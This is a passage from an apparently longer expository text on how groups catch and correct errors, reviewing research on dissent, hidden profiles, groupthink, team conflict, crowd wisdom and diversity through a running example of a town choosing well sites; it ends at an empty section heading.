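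Nemeth and Joel Wachtler tested the idea in 1983 with a puzzle. Participants in groups of six saw a simple figure and had to say which of six more complex drawings contained it. Three did, but only one was easy to spot. Confederates named the easy drawing and one difficult one, which was correct in some groups and incorrect in others. When four confederates gave this answer, participants tended to copy it. When only two gave it, participants copied less and found more correct drawings that nobody had mentioned. They did not make more wrong guesses, so they were not just being contrary. The results were the same whether or not the confederates were right about the difficult drawing.

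Other experiments that Butera and colleagues review found that people exposed to a minority view tried more strategies on a problem and looked for information on more sides of an issue. The link to better decisions is less direct. Anyone can check whether a drawing contains a hidden figure, but in a dispute over wells, a longer list of ideas may only add bad ones. Most of these studies also measured what individuals did after meeting a dissenting opinion, not what a group decided after arguing about it.

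### What agreeing groups leave unsaid

A group often has the facts it needs even though no one member knows them all. A hidden profile is a task in which the group can find the best option only by pooling facts that different members know separately. Suppose a plumber, an accountant and a farmer sit on the town's water committee and must choose between the landfill site and a hillside. In the table, a plus is a point in favor of a site, a minus is a point against it, and a blank means the member does not know the fact. Every fact counts equally.

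| Fact | Plumber | Accountant | Farmer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill site: the land is cheap | + | + | + | + |
| Landfill site: the water mains are close | + | + | + | + |
| Landfill site: nearby garden wells smell | − | | | − |
| Landfill site: the landfill has no liner | | − | | − |
| Landfill site: groundwater flows there from the landfill | | | − | − |
| **Landfill score** | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** | **−1** |
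| Hillside: the land is expensive | − | − | − | − |
| Hillside: a test well came up clean | + | | | + |
| Hillside: a state grant would pay for the pipes | | + | | + |
| Hillside: the spring there never runs dry | | | + | + |
| **Hillside score** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **+2** |

All three members arrive preferring the landfill site, although their combined knowledge clearly favors the hillside. If they vote immediately, they will unanimously choose the wrong site.

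Discussion may not help them. Suppose again that each person has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that all three know will come up about 88 percent of the time, while a fact that only one knows will come up half the time. The chance that the committee hears all three drawbacks of the landfill site is 12.5 percent. The real odds are probably worse, because people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

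Garold Stasser and William Titus first showed in 1985 that groups choose worse when the relevant facts are split among their members. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues report in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that 83 percent of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were split up. Later experiments have repeated this finding several times.

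Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement would help. They asked students to act as members of a committee hiring a pilot for an airline. Of the four candidates, one had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the experimenters divided the facts so that each student knew three good and three bad points about the best candidate, and four good and only two bad about each of the others. Students first wrote down their own choices. The experimenters then used these choices to form three-person groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and asked each group for a unanimous decision.

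| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Having a member who favored the best candidate made the biggest difference. That member had no better information than the others and could not have proved the choice right, but kept the candidate under discussion until more facts came out. The landfill residents might likewise be useful even without a laboratory report.

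Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 54 percent in groups that agreed, and they returned to those facts more often. In one of the agreeing groups, the members stated their preferences, saw that they matched and chose their candidate without mentioning any facts. The level of disagreement mattered little to the decision, as groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates.

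There is only weak evidence that disagreement helps when everyone in a group is wrong. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen correctly, the difference between 7 and 26 percent would not have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but only 12 percent of their divided groups found the best option, against 24 percent of the groups whose members' facts all favored the same option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the different result. Stasser and Titus split groups into opposing pairs instead of isolating one dissenter, and in most of their groups the members' actual preferences did not match the intended pattern.

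*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) also reported mixed results. None of the groups whose members initially agreed chose correctly, and only 5 percent of groups with one dissenter did. Half of the groups in which all three members disagreed chose correctly, but each of those groups included someone who had preferred the best option from the start.

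Real committees may also do worse than the pilot experiment suggests. The experimenters told each group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. A town council isn't told either of these things, and its members may stop looking as soon as they agree. Even with these hints, when members disagreed but none favored the best candidate at the start, about three-quarters of the groups chose the wrong one.

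### Real dissent and role-played dissent

A group that lacks disagreement could appoint someone to object. Organizations have long used such devil's advocates, and some designers now want software to fill this role. Nemeth suspected that pretending to disagree would not have the same effect as actually disagreeing.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. The participant learned that two of the others also favored low compensation. A third person either agreed or argued for high compensation, sometimes as a sincere opinion and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenting arguments were the same in both cases. Afterward, participants listed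 their thoughts, and the researchers separated the participants' own ideas from those they had repeated.

In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed, and varied whether people knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Varol (2018), summarizing this research for general readers, reports that sincere dissent raised both quantity and quality, while groups with a devil's advocate did little better than groups with no dissenter. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says one explanation is that people can't really argue with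 someone who is pretending.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates and other forms of structured debate improved group decisions, but they note that the structure of the debates may have helped. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred option.

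Real dissent and an appointed devil's advocate may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups decide repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that both disagreed and had a devil's advocate were the best at resisting putting more money into a losing choice. An appointed critic may therefore help most in a group that already has real critics, by giving them an opening to speak. In a group whose members have all stopped objecting, an appointed critic is a weaker substitute for real dissent.

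### What dissent costs

Dissent takes time. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, and groups that agreed for about 15. The extra eleven minutes are worth it for a better choice of pilot, but a council that settles dozens of routine matters in an evening doesn't have time for a long argument about each. How a group disagrees also affects how long it takes. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two structured methods in 25 groups working on a complicated plan, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, but took longer to finish.

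The goodwill that dissenters lose is harder to measure in a laboratory, where students argue for half an hour and then go home. Macmillan describes a 1951 experiment by Stanley Schachter in which groups taunted, attacked and rejected a confederate who kept disagreeing, but warmly welcomed one who disagreed at first and then gave in. The landfill residents have more to lose than the students because they will keep seeing their neighbors for years.

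Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that in lasting groups, sincere dissent tends to cause conflict and weaken cohesion, and may lead members to withdraw from the task or the group. They suggest that a shared identity could limit this damage if members also understood that differences of opinion can lead to better decisions. Their experiment could not test this because its groups met for only one afternoon, to choose a pilot.

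## Do cohesive groups silence their critics?

Members of lasting groups have friendships and loyalties to protect. Around 1970, the psychologist Irving Janis studied American foreign-policy failures and argued that protecting these bonds can be disastrous. He thought able officials had approved bad plans because they did not want to spoil a friendly atmosphere. Later research supports parts of his account but gives little support to his central claim that closeness itself leads to bad decisions.

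### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

Janis, in *Groupthink*, used the word for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His account has five steps:

1. Members come to like one another and to value their place in the group.
2. They grow reluctant to cause disunity, so they go easy on each other's ideas, even in their own thinking.
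3. Those with doubts keep quiet or play the doubts down, and the others take silence for agreement.
4. The group considers few options, ignores warnings and makes no plans for failure.
5. The decision turns out badly.

Janis did not think every close group goes wrong. He saw the most danger in a crisis, and in groups that are cut off from outside advice, have a leader who pushes a favorite plan, and lack orderly procedures. He accepted that people who feel welcome in a group are less afraid that others will punish them for objecting. But he thought closeness made members more inclined to believe that whatever the group proposed was sound. If so, a survey asking members whether they felt free to speak would not detect the problem.

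One of Janis's cases is the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. President Kennedy had approved a CIA plan to land a small force of Cuban exiles in Cuba. According to Janis, none of Kennedy's advisers had questioned the assumption that obsolete bombers could destroy Fidel Castro's air force. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to the plan in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. At a party, the president's brother Robert told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger should not press his objections any further. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the group's members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger.

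Friendship is only one possible reason for Schlesinger's silence. Once an adviser knows that his boss has decided, he has reason to keep quiet whether or not he likes his colleagues. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who concluded that the Bay of Pigs advisers agreed in public without being convinced in private. Documents declassified since Janis wrote also suggest that Kennedy judged the plan largely by its political consequences, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis believed.

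Janis's choice of cases is a more general weakness. He began with four famous disasters, later added Watergate, and compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Someone who starts from disasters can find close groups behind them without learning how often close groups decide well. McCauley checked each case for eight conditions said to favor groupthink. The Bay of Pigs had five, but so did the careful decision to blockade Cuba during the missile crisis. The Marshall Plan had four, while the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor had three.

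Philip Tetlock and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 1992, which Esser considers the most rigorous of the case studies. They used historical accounts to rate ten decisions and mostly agreed with Janis about which involved groupthink. But the pressure to agree was strongly linked to faults in how the group was organized and only weakly to its cohesion. In another study, of 19 international crises, those that American officials handled with more procedural faults tended to end worse for the United States, which supports the last step in Janis's account.

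### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters can study groups without knowing in advance which ones will fail. Esser reviews eleven laboratory studies, some of which created cohesion by putting friends together or by telling strangers that their personalities were compatible. Three found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, the opposite of what groupthink theory predicts. But in one of these, the cohesive groups discouraged dissent more, and in another they were more confident in their decisions and saw less risk in them. Members of cohesive groups may have felt freer to speak even though their groups were less willing to consider what they said.

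Leaders had a more consistent effect. When directive leaders stated their preferred solution early, groups tended to adopt it, although members agreed with it less in private. In another study, groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mentioned fewer facts. In the town, a mayor who opens the meeting by praising the new wells may do more to silence the landfill residents than their neighbors' friendships would.

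*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen and colleagues, 1994) combined nine laboratory studies and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on decision quality. Cohesion did more harm when it was based more on members liking one another, and less when it was based more on commitment to the task or pride in the group. Cohesive groups also made worse decisions when they were larger or had a directive leader. Nine studies are few for so many comparisons, but *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper) similarly attributed the link between cohesion and good performance to commitment to the task.

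The difference makes sense because council members who enjoy each other's company risk spoiling it by arguing about groundwater, while members who are determined to supply clean water have a reason to argue.

Orderly procedures may protect a cohesive group from poor decisions. In another paper called *Groupthink*, Callaway and Esser (1984) at first found no effect of cohesion. When they re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they were, moderately cohesive groups had made the best decisions, and highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. Because they re-sorted the groups afterward, this result is more a hypothesis for further research than a test.

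These experiments can't reproduce twenty years of living next door to someone, and they reveal little about shared identity, which people can feel even toward strangers. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues came closer to testing shared identity in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, where group members wore labels and discussed what they had in common. Some groups were also threatened by being told that future training classes would watch a video of their session if it went badly. The cohesive groups made poor decisions when threatened, while the less cohesive groups made poor decisions when there was no threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse ready for a poor result. This suggests that members had been protecting the group's image, and a town that has just celebrated its agreement on the wells also has an image to protect.

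### Members who criticize out of loyalty

People also criticize groups because they care about them. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) distinguishes dissent, which is challenging a group's norm to change it, from disengagement, which is distancing oneself from the group. Members who identify strongly with a group usually conform more than others. But Packer's normative conflict model predicts that they will challenge a norm when it conflicts with another standard they care about, especially if they think the norm is harming the group.

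*To dissent and protect* tested a version of this prediction on Republicans who disagreed with the usual view in their party. Those who identified strongly with the party were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly, but only when that view made them worry about the party's future. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* found the same difference between strongly and weakly identified group members when they were prompted to think in broader terms, which tends to bring long-term goals to mind. The proposed explanation is that loyal members want the group to be stable now and better later, and act on whichever goal is stronger at the moment. If that is right, a loyal resident may be least likely to object at the celebration of the new agreement, and more likely to object when asked what water the town's grandchildren will drink.

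These results concern what people say they are willing to do. People must also notice a problem before loyalty can motivate them to object, and friendly talk made the weaker groups in the course-credits experiment less likely to notice one.

The normative conflict model also helps to explain why, in other research, shared identity made people less willing to protest. Solvents in the new wells would harm the whole town, so a loyal resident has a reason to mention them. But putting the landfills on particular streets harms only one part of the town, so the same loyalty may make residents worry that complaining would divide their neighbors.

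### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

A shared identity may make people more receptive to criticism. In early experiments, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues had Australians read positive or negative comments about Australia from a fellow Australian or a foreigner. Readers tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but reacted more defensively to the same criticism from the foreigner, a pattern psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested whether readers reacted this way because they assumed foreigners knew too little about Australia. Readers were no more receptive to foreigners with long experience of the country than to other foreigners. Their reactions depended more on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive.

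This is a problem for error correction because even well-informed outsiders can be ignored. The effect has also held up in better tests. Many early studies had too few participants and relied on ratings that had no consequences for them. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, found the effect again in a large preregistered experiment. It was even larger among bystanders, whose own group was not the target, so defending one's own group can't be the whole explanation. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (2022) reports ten experiments with a total of 1,443 participants. People put off their own tasks to argue with outside critics and paid more to punish them than to punish insiders who made the same criticism. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) found the effect among African American, European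 American and Latino students.

These findings are some of the best evidence for the optimists. If the town's two camps come to see each other as neighbors, each may listen to objections it used to dismiss as attacks. But the experiments compared existing insiders with existing outsiders, and did not test whether turning rivals into insiders makes others listen to them more.

*Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which insiders lost their advantage as critics when listeners felt that their group was under threat. According to Song, Zuo and Wen (2020), people who identify strongly with their group react more negatively to criticism from an outsider than from an insider, while the difference is unclear among people who identify weakly. Stronger town loyalty might therefore help the landfill residents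 get a hearing but also make the council more hostile to a chemist from the state capital who has tested the groundwater.

### When disagreement turns personal

Listeners may also dismiss criticism from an insider if they take it as a personal attack. Researchers who study work teams therefore distinguish several kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work. Relationship conflict is about personalities and values, process conflict is about who does what, and status conflict is about rank.

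A 2012 meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups. It became a chapter of de Wit's *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013). Yuan, Yin and Sun later repeated the analysis with 268 samples in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. The table shows how each kind of conflict correlated with team performance.

| Kind of conflict | De Wit and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
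|---|---|---|
| Task | −.01 | −.09 |
| Relationship | −.16 | −.28 |
| Process | −.15 | −.33 |
| Status | not included | −.38 |

Disagreement about the work does much less harm than personal friction, but it does not help the average team. This counts against reading the experiments on dissent as proof that more argument means better work. The effect depends partly on the kind of work. Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service teams, where arguments hold up routine tasks. Their estimates imply a correlation between disagreement about the work and performance of about −.34 for those teams and −.05 for teams that make decisions. The correlation was also closer to zero in studies that measured performance later than conflict, so the average correlation may partly reflect teams arguing because they are already doing badly.

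Yuan and colleagues report a positive correlation of .19 between task conflict and decision quality, the outcome closest to error correction. The estimate comes from only eight samples, and its plausible range runs from −.29 to .67, so it could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

Task conflict does more damage where it comes with personal conflict. Yuan and colleagues' estimates for this pattern give a simple formula:

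r = .07 − .40c

In studies where task conflict and relationship conflict have a correlation of .6 among teams, meaning that the teams that argue about the work are mostly the ones with personal quarrels, the correlation between task conflict and performance is −.17. Where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, it is .07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Keeping arguments impersonal therefore seems to prevent harm, but there is little evidence that it makes argument helpful to the average team.

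De Wit and colleagues also found that teams with more relationship conflict were less cohesive (−.44), while task conflict had no average link with cohesion (.00). A group can apparently argue about its work and stay close. But members of teams with more task conflict trusted each other less (−.45). These figures don't show whether arguments reduce trust or distrustful people argue more.

Trust might still help people speak up without starting a feud. Psychological safety, a term from organizational research that Amy Edmondson made well known, is a shared belief that members can admit mistakes or question a plan without being humiliated or punished. Members don't have to like one another to have it, and close friends may lack it if they punish disagreement. In theory, a council with this belief could treat concerns about the solvents as a question about groundwater instead of an insult to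 its engineer. The two meta-analyses support the idea only indirectly, because they measured conflict and not psychological safety. The laboratory studies in which less directive leaders heard more facts also support it only indirectly.

### Which kinds of cohesion affect which steps

How cohesion affects error correction depends on what holds the group together. In the table, "good" evidence means repeated experiments, "fair" means several studies with indirect or mixed results, and "thin" means one or two studies or indirect support. Entries marked "guess" are inferences that these studies did not test.

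| What holds the group together | Noticing | Voicing | Hearing | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Hurts when groups are unequal (fair) | No clear effect (thin) | Helps by reducing personal friction (thin) | Hurts, especially under a directive leader (thin) |
| Shared identity | Hurts if it replaces older identities (fair) | Helps when the whole group is at risk, hurts when one part is (fair) | Helps insiders, except under threat (good); hurts outsiders (thin) | Hurts under threat (thin) |
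| Commitment to the task | No change (guess) | Helps (guess) | Helps (guess) | No change or a small benefit (thin) |
| Psychological safety | No change (guess) | Helps (thin) | Helps (thin) | No change (guess) |

The entries for revising are especially uncertain because they are based on the quality of groups' decisions, not on whether groups changed course after an objection. A group that chose badly may have heard an objection and refused to change its mind, or it may never have heard one.

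Commitment to the task is also safe only while members remember what the task is. Janis noticed that officials stayed loyal to policies that were plainly failing. A council that set out to provide clean water, for example, might become committed to its agreement instead, and respond to bad test results by ordering another test rather than moving the wells.

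## Viewpoint diversity and collective accuracy

Council members who feel free to speak can still reach a bad decision if they all make the same mistake. Viewpoint diversity means that members differ in their beliefs, information or ways of approaching a problem. It offers some protection because people who think differently are less likely to go wrong in the same way. The amount of protection depends on whether members' errors are related and on what happens when members start listening to one another.

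### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose five council members vote on whether the landfill site is safe. Each has a 70 percent chance of being right, whatever the others think. The majority is right if at least three members are:

- five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168
- four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

If five council members each have a 70 percent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority vote has about an 84 percent chance of being right, so the council is more reliable than any of its members. But if all five follow the same engineer's report, and that report has a 70 percent chance of being right, the council is no more reliable than the report.

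The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet gave the general form of this result, known as the jury theorem. The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each council member had a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right 32 percent of the time. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that mathematical arguments for the wisdom of large or diverse groups presuppose some level of ability.

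Most real groups fall between full independence and copying. If n people make estimates that are equally reliable, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, their average carries as much information as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 100 people have a correlation (r) of 0.1, their estimates are equivalent to about nine independent ones (100 / 10.9). Each person's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. Averaging shrinks the private part but not the shared part. Asking 1,000 people instead of 100 barely helps, since the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here. Halving the correlation to 0.05 helps much more, raising the number for the original 100 people to about 17.

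A related identity, the diversity prediction theorem, links a group's accuracy to the spread of its members' answers:

group's error = average individual error − diversity

The three quantities are the squared distances from the group's average to the truth, from each answer to the truth, and from each answer to the group's average. In the table, four residents estimate how much the wells will add to a household's yearly bill, before and after discussing it with each other. The true figure is $100.

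| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | $70, $90, $130, $150 | $105, $108, $112, $115 |
| Group's average | $110 | $110 |
| Average individual error | 1,100 | 114.5 |
| Diversity | 1,000 | 14.5 |
| Group's error | 100 | 100 |

Talking made these residents' individual estimates much more accurate but left the group's average exactly as wrong as before. The range of their estimates also no longer included the true figure, so a council that consulted them would hear four people agree on a number that is too high.

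### What happens when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues observed something close to this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw all 12 answers for two of the questions, only the group's average for another two, and no answers for the other two.

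Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's answers, their own converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value, at first near the middle of the range of answers, ended up closer to its edge, and this effect was larger when students saw only the average. Students also became more confident. The researchers concluded that social influence had undermined the group's wisdom and given its members false assurance.

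The identity suggests a milder reading. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirms this, so some of the students' extra confidence was justified. Becker also calculates that the experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement in the group's median.

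Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment, first published in 2017, with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone. The rest worked in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to before revising their own answer twice. Everyone in the decentralized networks had the same number of connections, while one randomly chosen person in each centralized network had far more than the others.

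In the decentralized networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent, but the average individual's error fell by 23 percent and the error of the group's median by 12 percent. People whose first answers were accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others toward the truth. In the centralized networks, the spread fell almost as much, but the group did not reliably become more accurate. It moved toward the central person's first answer, which helped only when that answer lay in the direction of the truth.

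A summary that everyone in a town reads may play a similar role to that central person. If so, a mediator's choice of what to include could matter more than how many residents contributed. This is an inference, since no AI took part in the experiment.

Factual questions about politics might be harder, because partisans may pay less attention to other people's answers. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) examined this concern. Exchanging answers made even politically uniform groups more accurate on factual questions and less polarized, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*. But the participants had a motive to be accurate, and Becker cautions that a group that wants to stir up controversy may behave differently.

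Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by reanalyzing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of how centralized the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed, so the same network can help with one question and harm with another. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, if most people start out wrong in the same direction, conversation can draw them more tightly around the wrong answer.

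*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes helps a group if its members have first voted independently, but harms it otherwise. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains the danger with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which color they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so your marbles and the first speaker's together are either evenly split or mostly red. That announcement tips the balance toward red, and the second adds slightly to it. You say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of them drew mostly blue.

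The group loses most of its information even though nobody in this line is cowardly or foolish. In experiments, some people ignored what others had announced and reported what their own marbles suggested, which helped everyone behind them. The landfill residents would help the town in the same way if they reported what they smelled before hearing what their neighbors thought.

### When a community gives up on the right answer

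People in a dispute have to decide which evidence is worth collecting. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, uses a model in which sharing results can make a scientific community stop investigating too soon.

Suppose a group of doctors can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new one that is slightly better, but they don't know whether the new drug is better or worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug that seems better, then updates that belief using results from their own patients and those of connected colleagues. If every doctor comes to believe the new drug is worse, nobody prescribes it, so they get no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

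An exaggerated version shows how this could happen. Say the new drug works 60 percent of the time, and the doctors think its success rate is either 60 or 40 percent. One doctor tries it on ten patients and cures only four. By Bayes' rule, this result multiplies the odds that the drug is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. A colleague who was 65 percent confident that the drug was better falls to 45 percent and stops using it. If everyone sees the result, everyone whose confidence was below about 69 percent will do the same. But if only two colleagues see it, the others will go on testing the drug and may find out how good it is.

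In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found this benefit only where learning was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and options that were nearly equal. In other settings, cutting connections only slowed learning.

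In the drug example, larger batches produce fewer misleading results that could spread. A drug that works 60 percent of the time will cure fewer than half the patients in about 17 percent of ten-patient batches, but in only about 2 percent of 100-patient batches. The size of the difference between the drugs also matters. Zollman's original simulations compared success rates of 0.500 and 0.501, so choosing the wrong drug would mean one fewer cure per thousand patients. Limited communication therefore helps most when choosing the wrong drug does the least harm per patient.

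Some experiments with people also favor limited contact. Zollman describes one in which a network with fewer links produced smaller individual and group errors than one that linked everyone to everyone else. But he concludes that more connections are neither good nor bad in general. For the town, the model's more useful lesson is to keep collecting evidence about an option most people have abandoned. The council could agree on the landfill wells and still pay somebody to keep sampling the groundwater.

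### Do diverse teams beat the best individuals?

Diversity may also help people find answers that none of them would reach alone. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individual performers.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) explains and repeats the computer simulation behind this claim. The simulation arranges 2,000 possible answers in a circle and gives each a random score from 1 to 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the list 3, 7, 12 looks three places ahead and moves there if the score is higher, then tries seven places, then twelve, and repeats the list until no step brings an improvement. Teams of nine work as a relay,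 each member starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher score.

In 1,000 simulation runs by Grim and colleagues, teams of randomly chosen solvers scored an average of 94.82, while teams of the nine best solvers averaged 92.53. The best solvers tended to have the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that whenever one is stuck another can find an improvement, and that there is a single best solver. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will beat a group of the same size made up of the best solvers.

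In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated, because it did not handle answers with equal scores, and trivial once corrected. Her example has six solvers, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. But the fifty best of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and they get stuck wherever one copy would. Because the theorem compares all the solvers with just one of them, it does not apply to hiring.

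Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random team. She added that this measure, which counts how often two solvers' lists disagree, could just as well be called hostility, and the simulation would then seem to support building teams whose members hate each other.

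Grim and colleagues answer part of this criticism. Teams built to include as many different step lengths as possible beat random ones by a clear margin, so the benefit comes from the range of methods a team can try. But they also found that the original result depends on the problem. When scores are random, a solver's performance on one problem doesn't predict its performance on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When neighboring answers had similar scores, skill carried over between problems and teams of the best solvers narrowly won. Random teams regained the lead when solvers could draw on a wider range of step lengths.

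Political theorists have used Hong and Page's result to argue that democracies make better decisions than experts do. The simulation can't support that claim, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that it offers no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The narrower lesson, that groups benefit from using different methods, seems sound. A council split evenly between two parties gains little if every member studies only the budget, whereas a hydrologist and a plumber who vote the same way may still catch each other's mistakes.

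### Political opponents who write together

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined how real political disagreement among Wikipedia editors related to the quality of about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much text they had added to articles about American conservatism or American liberalism, and measured a team's polarization by how widely its editors' inferred politics varied. They measured article quality with an algorithm that Wikimedia staff had trained on human ratings.

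Articles by more polarized teams had higher quality ratings, even after the researchers allowed for length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for politics, and by about 2 for social issues and science. One unit is a very large difference. With editors placed on a scale from −1 to 1, it separates a team of identical editors from one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the analysis used that raw scale, a rise of 0.04 in polarization would increase the odds of a higher rating for a political article by about 12 percent.

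The measures were also rough. Editors' scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with the party they named in a survey, based on 28 people, and the algorithm matched human quality ratings 63 percent of the time. Editors also chose what to edit and with whom. Those willing to work with opponents may be unusually patient or skilled, so teams of randomly chosen partisans might not produce the same results.

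The pages where editors discuss each article suggest how disagreement might have helped. Polarized teams debated more, but on fewer topics and in more varied terms. They were less abusive and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its requirement of a neutral point of view. One editor recalled an intense fight over an article related to homosexuality but admitted that "the article is in a better state" because of it.

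Balance between opposing sides seems to have mattered. Lone editors who challenged an article controlled by like-minded opponents described more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans. The three landfill residents are more like these lone editors than like participants in an evenly matched debate. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares Wikipedias in the Serbo-Croatian languages, also treats ideological division among the Serbian editors as a strength.

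Wikipedia's editors had to agree on a single text, under rules that both sides could invoke and that administrators enforced. This supports the view that a common task can make disagreement productive, but it also shows that opponents can correct each other without liking each other much.

### How distrust wastes evidence

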